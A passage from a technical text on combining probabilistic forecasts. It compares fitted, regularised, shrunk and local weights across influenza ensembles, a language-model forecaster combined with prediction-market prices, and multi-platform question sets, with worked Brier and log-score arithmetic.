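The features were the week of the season, the uncertainty of the second and third models' forecasts, and the latest level of influenza-like illness. Ray and Reich measured uncertainty by the number of possible outcomes needed to cover 90% of a model's probability. To limit overfitting, they chose three settings by leaving out one training season at a time: the number of rounds of trees, a penalty on the number of groups in each tree, and a penalty on the size of the constants added to the scores. Stronger limits keep the weights away from 0 and 1 and make them change more gradually as the features change.

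The table ranks the combinations by average log score on forecasts made before the start or peak of the season. Every fitted version had separate weights for each target and region.

| Weights | Features used | Average accuracy in the five test seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | highest |
| Feature-based, regularised | week | statistically indistinguishable from the highest |
| Equal | none | slightly lower |
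| Feature-based, regularised | week, uncertainty | slightly lower |
| Feature-based, regularised | week, uncertainty, recent illness | slightly lower |
| Feature-based, not regularised | week, uncertainty | much lower |

The two best combinations were about as accurate as the two better single models, and all four were much more accurate than the model based only on past seasons. Adding features beyond the week did not help, but regularisation clearly did. In an earlier version of the study, *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* (2017), the regularised weights beat the unregularised ones in 14 of 15 pairings of target and season.

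Combining the models made accuracy steadier. For the peak week, the ARIMA model was the best method in four of the five test seasons and the worst in 2015/16. In that season, equal weights and week-based weights each gave the actual peak week about 60% to 70% more probability than the ARIMA model did. Equal weights require no fitting, so this gain came from combining the models, not from adapting the weights. The week-based weights did have the best tenth-percentile results across all targets, regions and seasons. But Ray and Reich decided to examine consistency only after seeing the results, and they call for confirmation on new data.

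The 14 seasons of weekly forecasts provided less data than they seem to, because all of a season's forecasts of a region's peak share one outcome. Fewer than 14 seasons were also available for fitting the weights, because the ARIMA model needed earlier data to make its first forecasts. If each season counts as one case, the formula $(K-1)/(2n)$ from the section on influenza implies that fitting even constant weights for three models lowers the expected log score by about 0.07, or 7% of the probability given to the outcome. Weekly forecasts add some information, so the true loss is probably smaller. Ray and Reich could also have pooled the regions. The FluSight Network later found that separate weights for each region brought no benefit.

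Constant weights had the highest average score, even though another feature of the test may have favoured the week-based weights. Ray and Reich fitted all the weights to forecasts from the whole season but scored them only on forecasts made before the event. Late in a season, models that use current data already have data showing when the peak was, which raises their constant weights. Week-based weights can give these models less weight early in the season.

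### Weights fitted to the same part of the season

*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes a simpler way to make weights depend on the week, which the Delphi group used. For each new forecast, the group fitted convex weights to past forecasts of the same target made within four weeks of the same point in the season. Forecasts from all regions and past seasons counted equally. Six seasons and 11 regions give up to 66 outcomes for a season-wide target, several times as many as Ray and Reich had for each region.

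The group also reserved some weight for a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability, in case all the models missed what happened. By the rule of three, something that has not happened in $n$ cases is unlikely to have a probability above $3/n$, so with 66 cases the group reserved a weight of 4.5%.

With all of the group's models included, equal weights had a lower average log score than the best single model, but fitted weights had a higher one. Adapting the weights to the target and week had no major benefit over using a single fixed set. With only some of the models included, the adaptive weights scored the same or higher, sometimes by about 0.1, which means they gave about 10% more probability to the actual outcome. Their advantage seemed to grow with more seasons, fewer models and more variety among the models.

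Part of this gain may come from adapting the weights to the target rather than to the week. The fixed set covered every target, but the adaptive weights could use different models for short-term and season-wide targets, the division that worked best for the FluSight Network.

### How much sample size explains

Feature-based weights greatly outperformed equal weights with M4's 100,000 series, but did not outperform constant weights with 14 influenza seasons. This fits the idea that a flexible function needs many cases. Comparisons within the influenza studies are better evidence, because the task stays the same. In those studies, regularisation improved the weights, extra features did not, and the Delphi group's adaptive weights did better with more seasons.

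M4 and the influenza test differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of sample size. The reported M4 comparison is between FFORMA and equal weights, not between FFORMA and one set of weights fitted to all series. Such a set could also have given little weight to the three simplest methods, so some of FFORMA's 14% or 19% advantage may come from fitting weights at all, not from varying them. M4's nine methods were also more varied than the three influenza models, two of which used similar information, and M4 scored single-number forecasts. FFORMA learned from earlier parts of the same series it then forecast, whereas the influenza weights were applied to new seasons up to five years later.

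A direct test would be to train FFORMA on random samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 M4 series and compare it each time with a single set of weights fitted to the same sample. This would show how many series it takes before computing weights from features improves on using the same weights for every series.

Wang and colleagues suggest simulating extra series when real ones are scarce. This works for statistical methods, which can quickly forecast any number of artificial series. It is much less practical when one of the sources is a person, who would have to forecast each series and would know nothing about it beyond the numbers.

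## The AIA Forecaster: one language-model system, two markets, two different weights

SAGE's statistical models were of little use for the 55% of questions that had no clear historical record. A large language model can forecast these too, because it works from news reports and other text. Many such questions are also traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A $1 contract that trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, which pushes up the price, so the price is a forecast made by people with money at stake.

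In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model system from Bridgewater AIA Labs and fit weights to combine its forecasts with market prices. Ten agents, which run OpenAI's o3 model by default, search the news independently and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. Its revised forecast replaces the agents' average only if the supervisor reports high confidence. Finally, the system recalibrates the result.

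### The same regression on two sets of questions

Alur and colleagues used the two-source regression from the first section, restricted to convex weights, to find the weight on the system that gave the combination the lowest Brier score over past questions. They tested the combination by leaving out one question at a time, as the FluSight Network did with seasons. They measured the uncertainty in the weight with the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 new samples from the questions, with some questions repeated and others left out, and refitting the weight to each sample. The spread of the 1,000 weights indicates how much the result depends on which questions were in the data.

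They did this for the market questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasting systems with people. They also did it for 322 heavily traded ("liquid") markets on politics, economics and technology, each forecast on five dates.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 76 questions | 1,610 forecasts (322 markets) |
| Brier score, system alone | 0.075 | 0.126 |
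| Brier score, market alone | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the system | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval for that weight | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.12 to 0.47 |
| Brier score, combination (leave-one-out) | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the liquid markets, the combination beat both sources even though the system was clearly the weaker one. On the ForecastBench questions, the combination did worse than the system alone.

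The published scores and weights let us estimate how other weights would have done. If $D$ is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, the best weight on the system is one half plus the market's Brier score minus the system's, divided by $2D$. Solving for $D$ gives about 0.029 for the first set and 0.045 for the second, which correspond to typical gaps of 17 and 21 percentage points. The identity in the first section then gives approximate scores for any fixed weight.

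| Fixed weight on the system | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (market alone) | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| 0.50 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 0.87 | 0.075 | 0.119 |
| 1 (system alone) | 0.075 | 0.126 |

Equal weights would have done about as well as the fitted weights on both sets. On the liquid markets, the fitted weights were better by only about 0.001.

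### Why fitting hurt on the 76 questions

The interval from 0.42 to 1.00 means that the 76 questions are consistent both with splitting the weight roughly equally and with ignoring the market. Any weight in that range would have scored between about 0.075 and 0.081, so the data give little basis for choosing among them.

There was also almost nothing to gain, since even the best weight in hindsight would have lowered the system's own score by only about 0.0005. By the formula in the section on surveys, fitting one weight to 76 cases should cause a loss of about 0.001, twice the possible gain. The actual loss was about 0.004, and one or two questions may explain it. The squared gaps between the system and the market add up to only about 2.2 over all 76 questions, so a single question on which they differed by 80 percentage points would supply nearly 30% of the information about the weight.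 Leaving that question out when fitting the weight would move the weight a long way, and in the wrong direction for that question.

The comparison slightly understates the value of the combination, because nobody knew beforehand that the system alone would do best. Someone who had relied on the market alone would have scored 0.097.

The larger set has 1,610 forecasts but only 322 markets, and the five forecasts of each market share one outcome, so it has fewer independent cases than forecasts. Alur and colleagues probably allowed for this, because their published interval is about as wide as the formula for the variance of a fitted weight gives for 322 cases, and more than twice as wide as it gives for 1,610. One of the published limits must be a misprint, though. They report an interval of 0.53 to 0.80 for the market's weight and 0.12 to 0.47 for the system's, but the two weights sum to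 one, so the first interval would make the second 0.20 to 0.47.

### Why the weights do not carry over

Using the liquid markets' weight of 0.33 on the ForecastBench questions would have raised the Brier score from 0.075 to about 0.083. Using the ForecastBench weight of 0.87 on the liquid markets would have hurt accuracy more, giving a score of about 0.119, which is worse than the market's forecast alone. The two weights differ by roughly two standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

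The "market" forecasts came from different kinds of sources in the two sets. ForecastBench takes its market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus is a forecasting website where people do not trade. The markets in the liquid set all came from one trading platform, and each had at least 5,000 contracts traded.

The system may have differed too. Alur and colleagues found that it scored 0.085 on the ForecastBench questions without the market price and 0.075 with the price in its instructions. The regression's figure is also 0.075, so they probably used the version with the price. If so, the weight of 0.87 measures how much of the system's departure from the price to keep, like the weights of the drug firm's managers, who had seen the model's forecast. The market's small remaining weight would not mean that its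 price was uninformative, because the system had already used it.

Both sets consist of past questions, so the searches may have returned articles written after the forecast date. Such leaks would inflate the system's weight, since the market price contains no later information. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious ForecastBench questions with 50%, the Brier score rose by less than 0.001. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) used other search tools and repeated their searches after the questions had settled. Despite date filters, the results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of questions.

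A live test avoids this problem. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues had the system forecast open markets, chosen by the same rules as the liquid set, without giving it the price. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). This regression always gives the more accurate source more than half the weight, so if fitted to these markets it would have given the system more than 0.5 instead of 0.33. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the two statistically. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to treat 0.33 as settled for liquid markets.

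### Recalibration as a second test of transfer

Alur and colleagues also tested whether a fitted recalibration carries over to new questions. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the system multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, as SAGE did. The constant is the square root of 3, about 1.73, which turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.8 into 0.92. Alur and colleagues call this adjustment Platt scaling. They took the constant from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid overfitting.

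They compared it with fitted corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, where the uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1140. They fitted each correction twice, once on the same questions, leaving out one at a time, and once on an older set of forecasting questions from a different research group.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on the older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
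| Isotonic regression (any curve that never falls) | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Fitting Platt scaling to the same kind of questions improved on the fixed constant from theory by only 0.0005. When fitted to the older questions, Platt scaling lost about half of its benefit, and isotonic regression, the most flexible of the three methods, lost nearly all of its benefit. The constant was therefore the better choice for anyone without several hundred resolved questions of the same kind.

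Recalibration may help less than it appears to in the table. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 equals that of the agents' plain average, and 0.1076 equals that of the complete system. The supervisor alone lowered the score to 0.1125, so part of the improvement may come from the supervisor.

### Language models, experts and markets in late 2026

The system's weights date from 2025, and language-model forecasters have improved a lot since. The best evidence comes from Metaculus, which runs tournaments where automated forecasters ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. Its score compares the median forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals, and is negative when the bots did worse. Metaculus reports a score of −20.03 for the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 for spring 2026, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions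 for the spring score. The next score was −0.26, far too small a gap to distinguish from zero (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In another Metaculus contest, bots held five of the top ten places in August (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems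 with a fixed human baseline. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the professionals there competed live.

Markets remain harder to beat. ForecastBench supplies the current price with its market questions, and by August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of them scored worse than the price, and that none beat it after correction for the number of tests.

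Tao and colleagues compared language models with the market on 144 questions from September 2026, giving the models a fixed set of search results but not the market price. All the models were less accurate than the market. They might still deserve some weight, because combining the market with a less accurate forecaster can produce a forecast more accurate than the market alone, as it did with the AIA Forecaster.

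*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined market prices with the FluSight ensemble on 16 weekly markets about influenza hospitalisations. On both the Brier and the log score, the best combination gave the ensemble all the weight and the market none. The sample is small and covers only one season, and the study chose the weight in hindsight.

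Weights fitted to older models therefore go out of date, but this may reduce accuracy less than using weights from the wrong kind of market. Suppose the AIA Forecaster improved until it matched the market's Brier score of 0.111 on the liquid markets, while the typical gap between their forecasts stayed the same. Its best weight would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, but keeping the old weight would worsen the combined Brier score by only about 0.001. Using the weight of 0.87 from the other set worsened it by about 0.013.

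### Combining several language models

One way to improve the language-model side is to combine different models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but excluding it reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts were the least like the others'. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the mixes on the same questions, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

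Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, fitted their weights on separate training data. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and, in each group, combined pairs that excluded the most accurate member. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat that member. With about 70 pairs per group, some may have done so by luck. Adding more models did not consistently help. Metaculus likewise found that teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well, while larger teams did worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. These teams used unweighted medians, so weak bots counted as much as strong ones.

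*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a much larger gain from fitting. A logistic regression on the forecasts of 15 models, fitted to 160 older questions, scored 0.241 on 94 newer ones, against 0.313 for the plain average. Nine models got negative weights, and models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The models had no access to search, and their average was barely better than a coin toss at telling true statements from false ones. The regression beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, as one would expect if it mostly pulled overconfident forecasts towards 50%, so much of the gain may be recalibration.

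Another problem with Douven's older questions is that some models had probably learned the outcomes in training. Weights fitted to such questions partly reflect memory, which doesn't help predict future events. On the full set of 208 original questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 36% higher than that of the large commercial models. On questions that resolved after every model's training ended, it was 9% higher.

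None of these studies varied the weights by situation. *TimeSeek* (2026) proposes this as a next step, with the weights on markets and models depending on when the forecast is made and how uncertain the question is.

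## Nine forecasting platforms: separate weights for each, shrunk towards a common set

The AIA Forecaster's best weight was 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.33 on another, which suggests that a language model's weight should differ by platform. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji tested this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), using 4,974 yes-or-no questions from nine platforms. Two of the platforms are prediction markets (Polymarket, which uses real money, and Manifold), two supply questions answered by forecasting crowds, and five provide data such as economic statistics and share prices.

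Every question already had a forecast. This was the price for market questions and the combined probability for crowd questions. For the data questions, Tiwari and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four or five simple statistical models, such as ARIMA. They then obtained a probability from each of four openly available language models, two gpt-oss models from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta. They gave these models only the question, the date and the rules for resolving it, with no access to news search or the existing forecast.

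### When disagreement corrects the existing forecast

As the first section showed, a weaker source can still improve a stronger one. To see when a language model does this, write $g$ for the existing forecast, $f$ for the model's and $y$ for the outcome. The combination moves a share $\lambda$ of the way from $g$ to $f$, so $\lambda$ is the model's combination weight:

$$h = g + \lambda(f - g) .$$

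Let $A = E[(f-g)^2]$ be the average squared disagreement, and let $M = E[(f-g)(y-g)]$ be the average product of the disagreement and the correction that $g$ needed. The expected Brier score of the combination is then

$$E[(h-y)^2] = E[(g-y)^2] - 2\lambda M + \lambda^2 A ,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda^* = M/A$, the same formula as for the share of a manager's adjustment that the drug firm should keep. At that weight the combination improves on the existing forecast by $M^2/A$.

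For example, suppose that on many questions a market's price implies 70% and a model forecasts 50%. If 65% of these events happen, the best forecast is 65%, which is a quarter of the way from the market's price to the model's forecast. The model gets this weight even though it is off by 15 percentage points and the market by only 5, because the market's price is too high and the model's forecast is lower. If 70% of the events happen, $M$ is zero and so is the model's best weight. If 75% happen, the best weight is −0.25, because a low forecast from the model indicates that the market's price is too low.

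Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the model's own Brier score, so the model should get a positive weight whenever its score is worse than the existing forecast's by less than $A$. The best of the four language models scored 0.095, while the existing forecasts scored 0.076 after recalibration. The difference of 0.019 is the square of about 14 percentage points, so this model should get a positive weight if its forecasts typically differ from the existing ones by more than about 14 points.

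### What separate weights can gain

Now let the situations differ. Situation $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the questions and has its own average squared disagreement $A_k$ and best weight $\lambda_k$. Using any other weight $\lambda$ there raises the expected Brier score by $A_k(\lambda-\lambda_k)^2$, the same parabola as in the section on surveys. The best common weight is therefore an average of the situations' best weights, in which situations with more disagreement count for more:

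$$\bar\lambda = \frac{\sum_k \pi_k A_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k \pi_k A_k}, \qquad \text{gain from separate weights} = \sum_k \pi_k A_k (\lambda_k - \bar\lambda)^2 .$$

The gain from using separate weights is the average, across situations, of $A_k$ times the squared gap between a situation's best weight and the common one. It is large only if the best weights differ and the model often disagrees with the existing forecast.

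Suppose two situations are equally frequent, both have an $A$ of 0.02 (a typical disagreement of 14 percentage points), and the model's best weights are 0.3 in one and 0 in the other. The common weight is then 0.15, which improves on the existing forecast's Brier score by 0.00045. Separate weights improve it by a further 0.02 × 0.15², which is also 0.00045, so the common weight captures half of what the model can add.

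This identity applies to the best weights, which nobody knows in advance. According to the formula for the error added by fitting, one extra weight worsens a Brier score of about 0.075 by 0.075 divided by the number of past questions. In the example, separate weights therefore start to improve the score only after about 170 questions.

### From common weights to platform weights

Tiwari and colleagues begin with a regression of the outcomes on five forecasts, the existing one and those of the four language models, using questions from all platforms. The weights must sum to one but can be negative, and a small penalty discourages large ones. This gives the common weights. They then fit the same regression to each platform's questions alone. For a platform with $n$ resolved questions, the final weights are

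$$\mathbf w = \frac{n}{n+50}\,\mathbf w_{\text{platform}} + \frac{50}{n+50}\,\mathbf w_{\text{common}} .$$

A platform's own weights count for 0.55 of the final weights if it has 61 resolved questions, like the smallest platform, and for 0.97 if it has 1,904, like Polymarket. If a platform's own regression gave the language models a total weight of 0.40 and the common regression gave them 0.12, their final weight would be 0.27 with 61 questions and 0.39 with 1,904.

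Signed weights can push the combined forecast below 0 or above 1, so the method next clips it to between 0 and 1. Clipping changed about 2% of the combined forecasts. Finally, isotonic regression recalibrates the result.

The system fits the weights for each forecast using only questions that had resolved by the forecast date. It recalibrates using only past combined forecasts, each computed with the weights available at the time. Until 150 questions have resolved, the system returns the existing forecast unchanged. After that, a new platform starts with the common weights, so the cold-start problem is milder than it was for SAGE.

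The form $n/(n+50)$ agrees with the arithmetic of shrinkage in the section on surveys, where the best share for fitted weights was $G/(G+C)$. Here $G$ is the possible gain from a platform's own best weights over the common ones. The cost $C$ of fitting four free weights is about $4V/n$, where $V$ is the lowest achievable Brier score. Substituting this gives a share of

$$\frac{G}{G+C} = \frac{n}{n + 4V/G} .$$

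With a $V$ of 0.075, the constant of 50 is right if $G$ is 0.006. The measured gain from platform weights was only about 0.001. Error in fitting the weights had already reduced that gain, but even allowing for this, a constant above 100 seems more suitable. The choice made little difference, though. Tiwari and colleagues tried constants from 10 to 200 with several penalty sizes, and the best setting improved the Brier score by only 0.0001.

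### How much the platform weights added

The table shows the Brier scores on all 4,974 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.09461 |
| Best combination of the language models | 0.08731 |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.07573 |
| Common weights, convex | 0.07475 |
| Common weights, signed | 0.07428 |
| Platform weights, convex | 0.07386 |
| Platform weights, signed and shrunk | 0.07319 |

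The recalibrated existing forecast is the right benchmark because mixing an overconfident forecast with almost any moderate one improves it by making it less extreme. Without recalibration, that improvement would look like information from the language models.

The full method improved on this benchmark by 0.00254, or 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. Platform weights account for 0.00109 of the improvement, with an interval from 0.00033 to 0.00186. Tiwari and colleagues had specified 0.001 as the smallest gain of practical interest, so the gain from platform weights may be too small to matter. However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole platform effect, because only six of 1,000 shuffles of the platform labels produced a gain as large as the real one.

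Allowing negative weights improved the score by 0.0005 with common weights and by 0.0007 with platform weights, not much less than the gain from giving each platform its own weights. About a fifth of the fitted weights were negative. The four models come from two families, so they probably share many errors, and negative weights can subtract some of these. With thousands of past questions, the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero would have reduced accuracy.

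Shrinkage contributed only about 0.0002, while the final recalibration contributed 0.0007. About 90% of the questions came from four platforms with at least 600 questions each, and the common weights eventually had little influence on those platforms. Shrinkage matters more for the small platforms. Fitting four free weights to Wikipedia's 61 questions would worsen its Brier score by about 0.009, twice the improvement the method achieved there.

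| Platform | Questions | Existing forecast's Brier score | Improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.060 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.073 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| ForecastBench crowds | 912 | 0.058 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER (crowd) | 601 | 0.072 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
| FRED (US economic data) | 214 | 0.168 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
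| Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.242 | 0.0003 | −0.0002 to 0.0009 |
| DBnomics (weather) | 78 | 0.150 | 0.0001 | −0.0005 to 0.0008 |
| ACLED (armed conflict) | 72 | 0.155 | 0.0059 | −0.0006 to 0.0124 |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.141 | 0.0044 | −0.0011 to 0.0099 |

Polymarket supplied 38% of the questions but only 6% of the total improvement. Its prices were already accurate, so there was little left to correct. On Yahoo Finance the existing forecast barely beat a constant 50%, which scores 0.25, but the improvement was also close to zero, probably because the language models had no useful information to add.

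### Participation and confidence

Tiwari and colleagues also examined whether language models help less when more people are trading or forecasting. They divided the questions on each market and crowd platform into quarters by participation. The language models' total weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter with the lowest participation, then 0.15 and 0.08, and 0.03 in the quarter with the highest.

These averages are hard to interpret. At any given time, the method gives every question on a platform the same weights, and each quarter contains the same mix of platforms. The averages can therefore differ only because busy and quiet questions came at different times. For instance, participation on a platform may have grown while the models' weight there was falling.

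A separate test avoids this problem. For each quarter, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a single weight for the average of the four models on the earlier 80% of the questions and applied it to the rest. The Brier score improved by 0.0020 in the quarter with the lowest participation, then by 0.0013, 0.0007 and 0.0001 as participation rose, and the interval for the last quarter included zero. This is much better evidence that participation matters, although questions with high participation may also differ from the others in other ways. A plausible explanation is that a larger crowd has already used most of the information a language model could add. The method's weights do not depend on participation, so adding it as a feature is an obvious next step.

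The models' confidence was a poor guide to when to give them more weight. When Tiwari and colleagues used it to predict whether a model would beat the existing forecast, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Predictions based on past results reached an AUC of 0.68.

### Independent and informed forecasts

In the main test, Tiwari and colleagues did not give the language models the existing forecasts. They repeated the test with the existing forecast in the instructions, and compared the two versions on the same questions.

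| | Independent | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average disagreement (percentage points) | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Models' total weight | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Improvement from combining | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Giving the models the existing forecast made them slightly more accurate but halved how much they improved that forecast when combined with it. Their forecasts moved towards the existing one, which the combination already included, so they lost some useful disagreement with it. Tiwari and colleagues do not give an interval for the drop in improvement.

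An earlier live test had a similar result. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then revised their forecasts after seeing the median of the human crowd. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But an equally weighted average of the model's first forecast and the crowd's median scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, significantly better than the revised forecasts.

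Newer models may show the same tendency. When Tao and colleagues showed market prices to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap between its forecasts and the prices shrank by only about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so copying the price would have been more accurate.

People behave similarly. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who viewed more public information put less weight on their private information. This made their own forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate, because the average left out useful private information. According to WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the average beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time when users could not see one another's estimates, and 57% when they could.

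A model's forecast is therefore usually better on its own if the model has seen the price, but usually better for combining if it hasn't. A system can collect both forecasts by recording one before showing the model the price and one after.

### Hierarchical stacking

The constant of 50 in the shrinkage formula was fixed in advance. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data instead. They give source $k$ a score $\alpha_{jk}$ in situation $j$, turn the scores into convex weights with a softmax, as FFORMA does, and assume that each source's scores follow a normal distribution across situations:

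$$\alpha_{jk} \sim N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2) .$$

The mean $\mu_k$ serves as the common weight, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much the source's score varies between situations. If $\sigma_k$ is zero for every source, all situations share the same weights. If it is very large, each situation's weights are estimated separately.

The estimated score is approximately a weighted average of the situation's own best score and $\mu_k$. If the variance of the situation's own estimate is $c/n$ with $n$ past cases, its share in that average is

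$$\frac{n}{n + c/\sigma_k^2} ,$$

which has the same form as Tiwari and colleagues' formula. The difference is that $c/\sigma_k^2$ replaces the fixed 50, so shrinkage is strong when the situations seem alike and weak when they clearly differ.

For example, two models might have equal common weights, while one situation's own cases suggest a weight of 0.88 for the first model, which corresponds to a score of 2. If $c/\sigma_k^2$ is 50, ten past cases give an estimated score of 0.33 and a weight of 0.58. With 200 cases, the estimated score is 1.6 and the weight is 0.83.

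Yao and colleagues draw many plausible sets of scores and average the resulting weights. They don't use the single most probable set because that set always gives every situation the same scores, with $\sigma_k$ at zero. They can also assume that similar situations have similar weights, which helps when data are scarce.

They tested the method on opinion polls before the 2016 US presidential election. Eight models forecast each poll a week ahead, and the weights could vary between the 50 states. They fitted the weights only to the previous four weeks of polls, because conditions changed during the campaign. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score, followed by common weights. Separate weights for each state were the worst of the combinations, even in the states with the most polls. Hierarchical stacking did about as well as common weights in states with few polls and better in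 the others.

A second test used a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells might contain arsenic. Five statistical models predicted whether a household would switch to a neighbour's well, and the models' weights depended on features such as the arsenic level and the education of the head of the household. Without shrinkage, nearly all the weights were close to 0 or 1. Only 7% of respondents had a high school education or more, so chance largely determined the weights for that group. Hierarchical stacking again had the best log score, and unshrunk weights did especially badly when Yao and colleagues used less training data.

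### Local prediction pools

Both methods so far assume that someone has divided the questions into situations or chosen a function that computes the weights. In *Local prediction pools*, Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021) instead weight each source by its score on past cases that resemble the new one. The forecaster chooses a few measured conditions for comparing cases and a distance called the caliper width. Past cases within that distance of the new one count as similar. A softmax then turns each source's total log score on the similar cases (here higher is better) into a weight.

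With no similar cases, all the totals are zero and the weights are equal. The weights become more unequal as similar cases accumulate. If one of two sources averages a log score 0.1 better than the other, its weight is 0.52 after one similar case, 0.73 after ten and 0.99 after 50. Near-equal weights guard against overfitting when there are few similar cases, but when there are many, nearly all the weight goes to one source even if a mixture would forecast better. To remedy this, Oelrich and colleagues suggest either scaling the scores down before computing the weights or fitting convex weights by stacking on the similar cases alone.

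They tested these methods on quarterly US forecasts from four statistical models for 2010 to early 2019, and on a bicycle-hire company's daily rentals. For the US forecasts, quarters counted as similar if they had similar growth, inflation, interest rates and purchasing managers' survey results. For the bicycle rentals, the conditions were the weather and whether the day was a family holiday, neither of which any of the models used. The table shows total log scores (higher is better).

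| Forecast | Equal weights | Common fitted weights | Stacking on similar cases | Caliper weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rate | 34.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| US GDP growth | −31.4 | −28.9 | −27.6 | −28.2 |
| US inflation | −20.4 | −23.3 | −19.5 | −16.1 |
| Bicycle rentals | 93.2 | 123.1 | 137.8 | 125.8 |

Local weights made little difference for interest rates and growth. For inflation, common fitted weights did worse than equal weights because nearly all the weight went to the model with the best overall record. Caliper weights gave more weight to another model in the conditions where it did well. They beat common weights by 7.2 points over 37 quarters, equivalent to giving about 21% more probability to the outcome in a typical quarter. That is a large gain, but 37 quarters is a small sample. In forecasts of about 330 days of rentals, stacking on similar days beat common weights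 by about 5% a day.

The number of past cases needed rises quickly with the number of conditions, since few cases are similar on all of them. Oelrich and colleagues had eight possible conditions for the US forecasts but used four, because they had only about 150 past quarters.

### Flexible methods did no better

Tiwari and colleagues tried their own versions of both methods. For their local pool, they used only past questions from the same platform and compared them on six features, including the existing forecast, the time until resolution and the difference between the models' forecasts and the existing one. Their hierarchical method was a logistic regression whose coefficients could differ between platforms, with a penalty that pulled the coefficients together. They also tried boosted trees and a logistic regression in which only the intercept differed between platforms.

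All four had slightly better Brier scores (0.07302 to 0.07316) than the platform weights (0.07319), but none of the differences was statistically significant. So with nearly 5,000 questions, features of the individual question added almost no detectable improvement over knowing the platform. The local pool's weights may be better than this comparison suggests, because its description includes no recalibration step, while recalibration improved the platform weights' score from 0.07384 to 0.07319.

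### Later questions and newer models

The language models made their forecasts after the questions had resolved, so they could have seen the answers. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training data ended, and the models could not search for news articles. But the stated training dates could still be wrong, which Tiwari and colleagues could not rule out. Any leak would inflate the models' weights, as it could for the AIA Forecaster.

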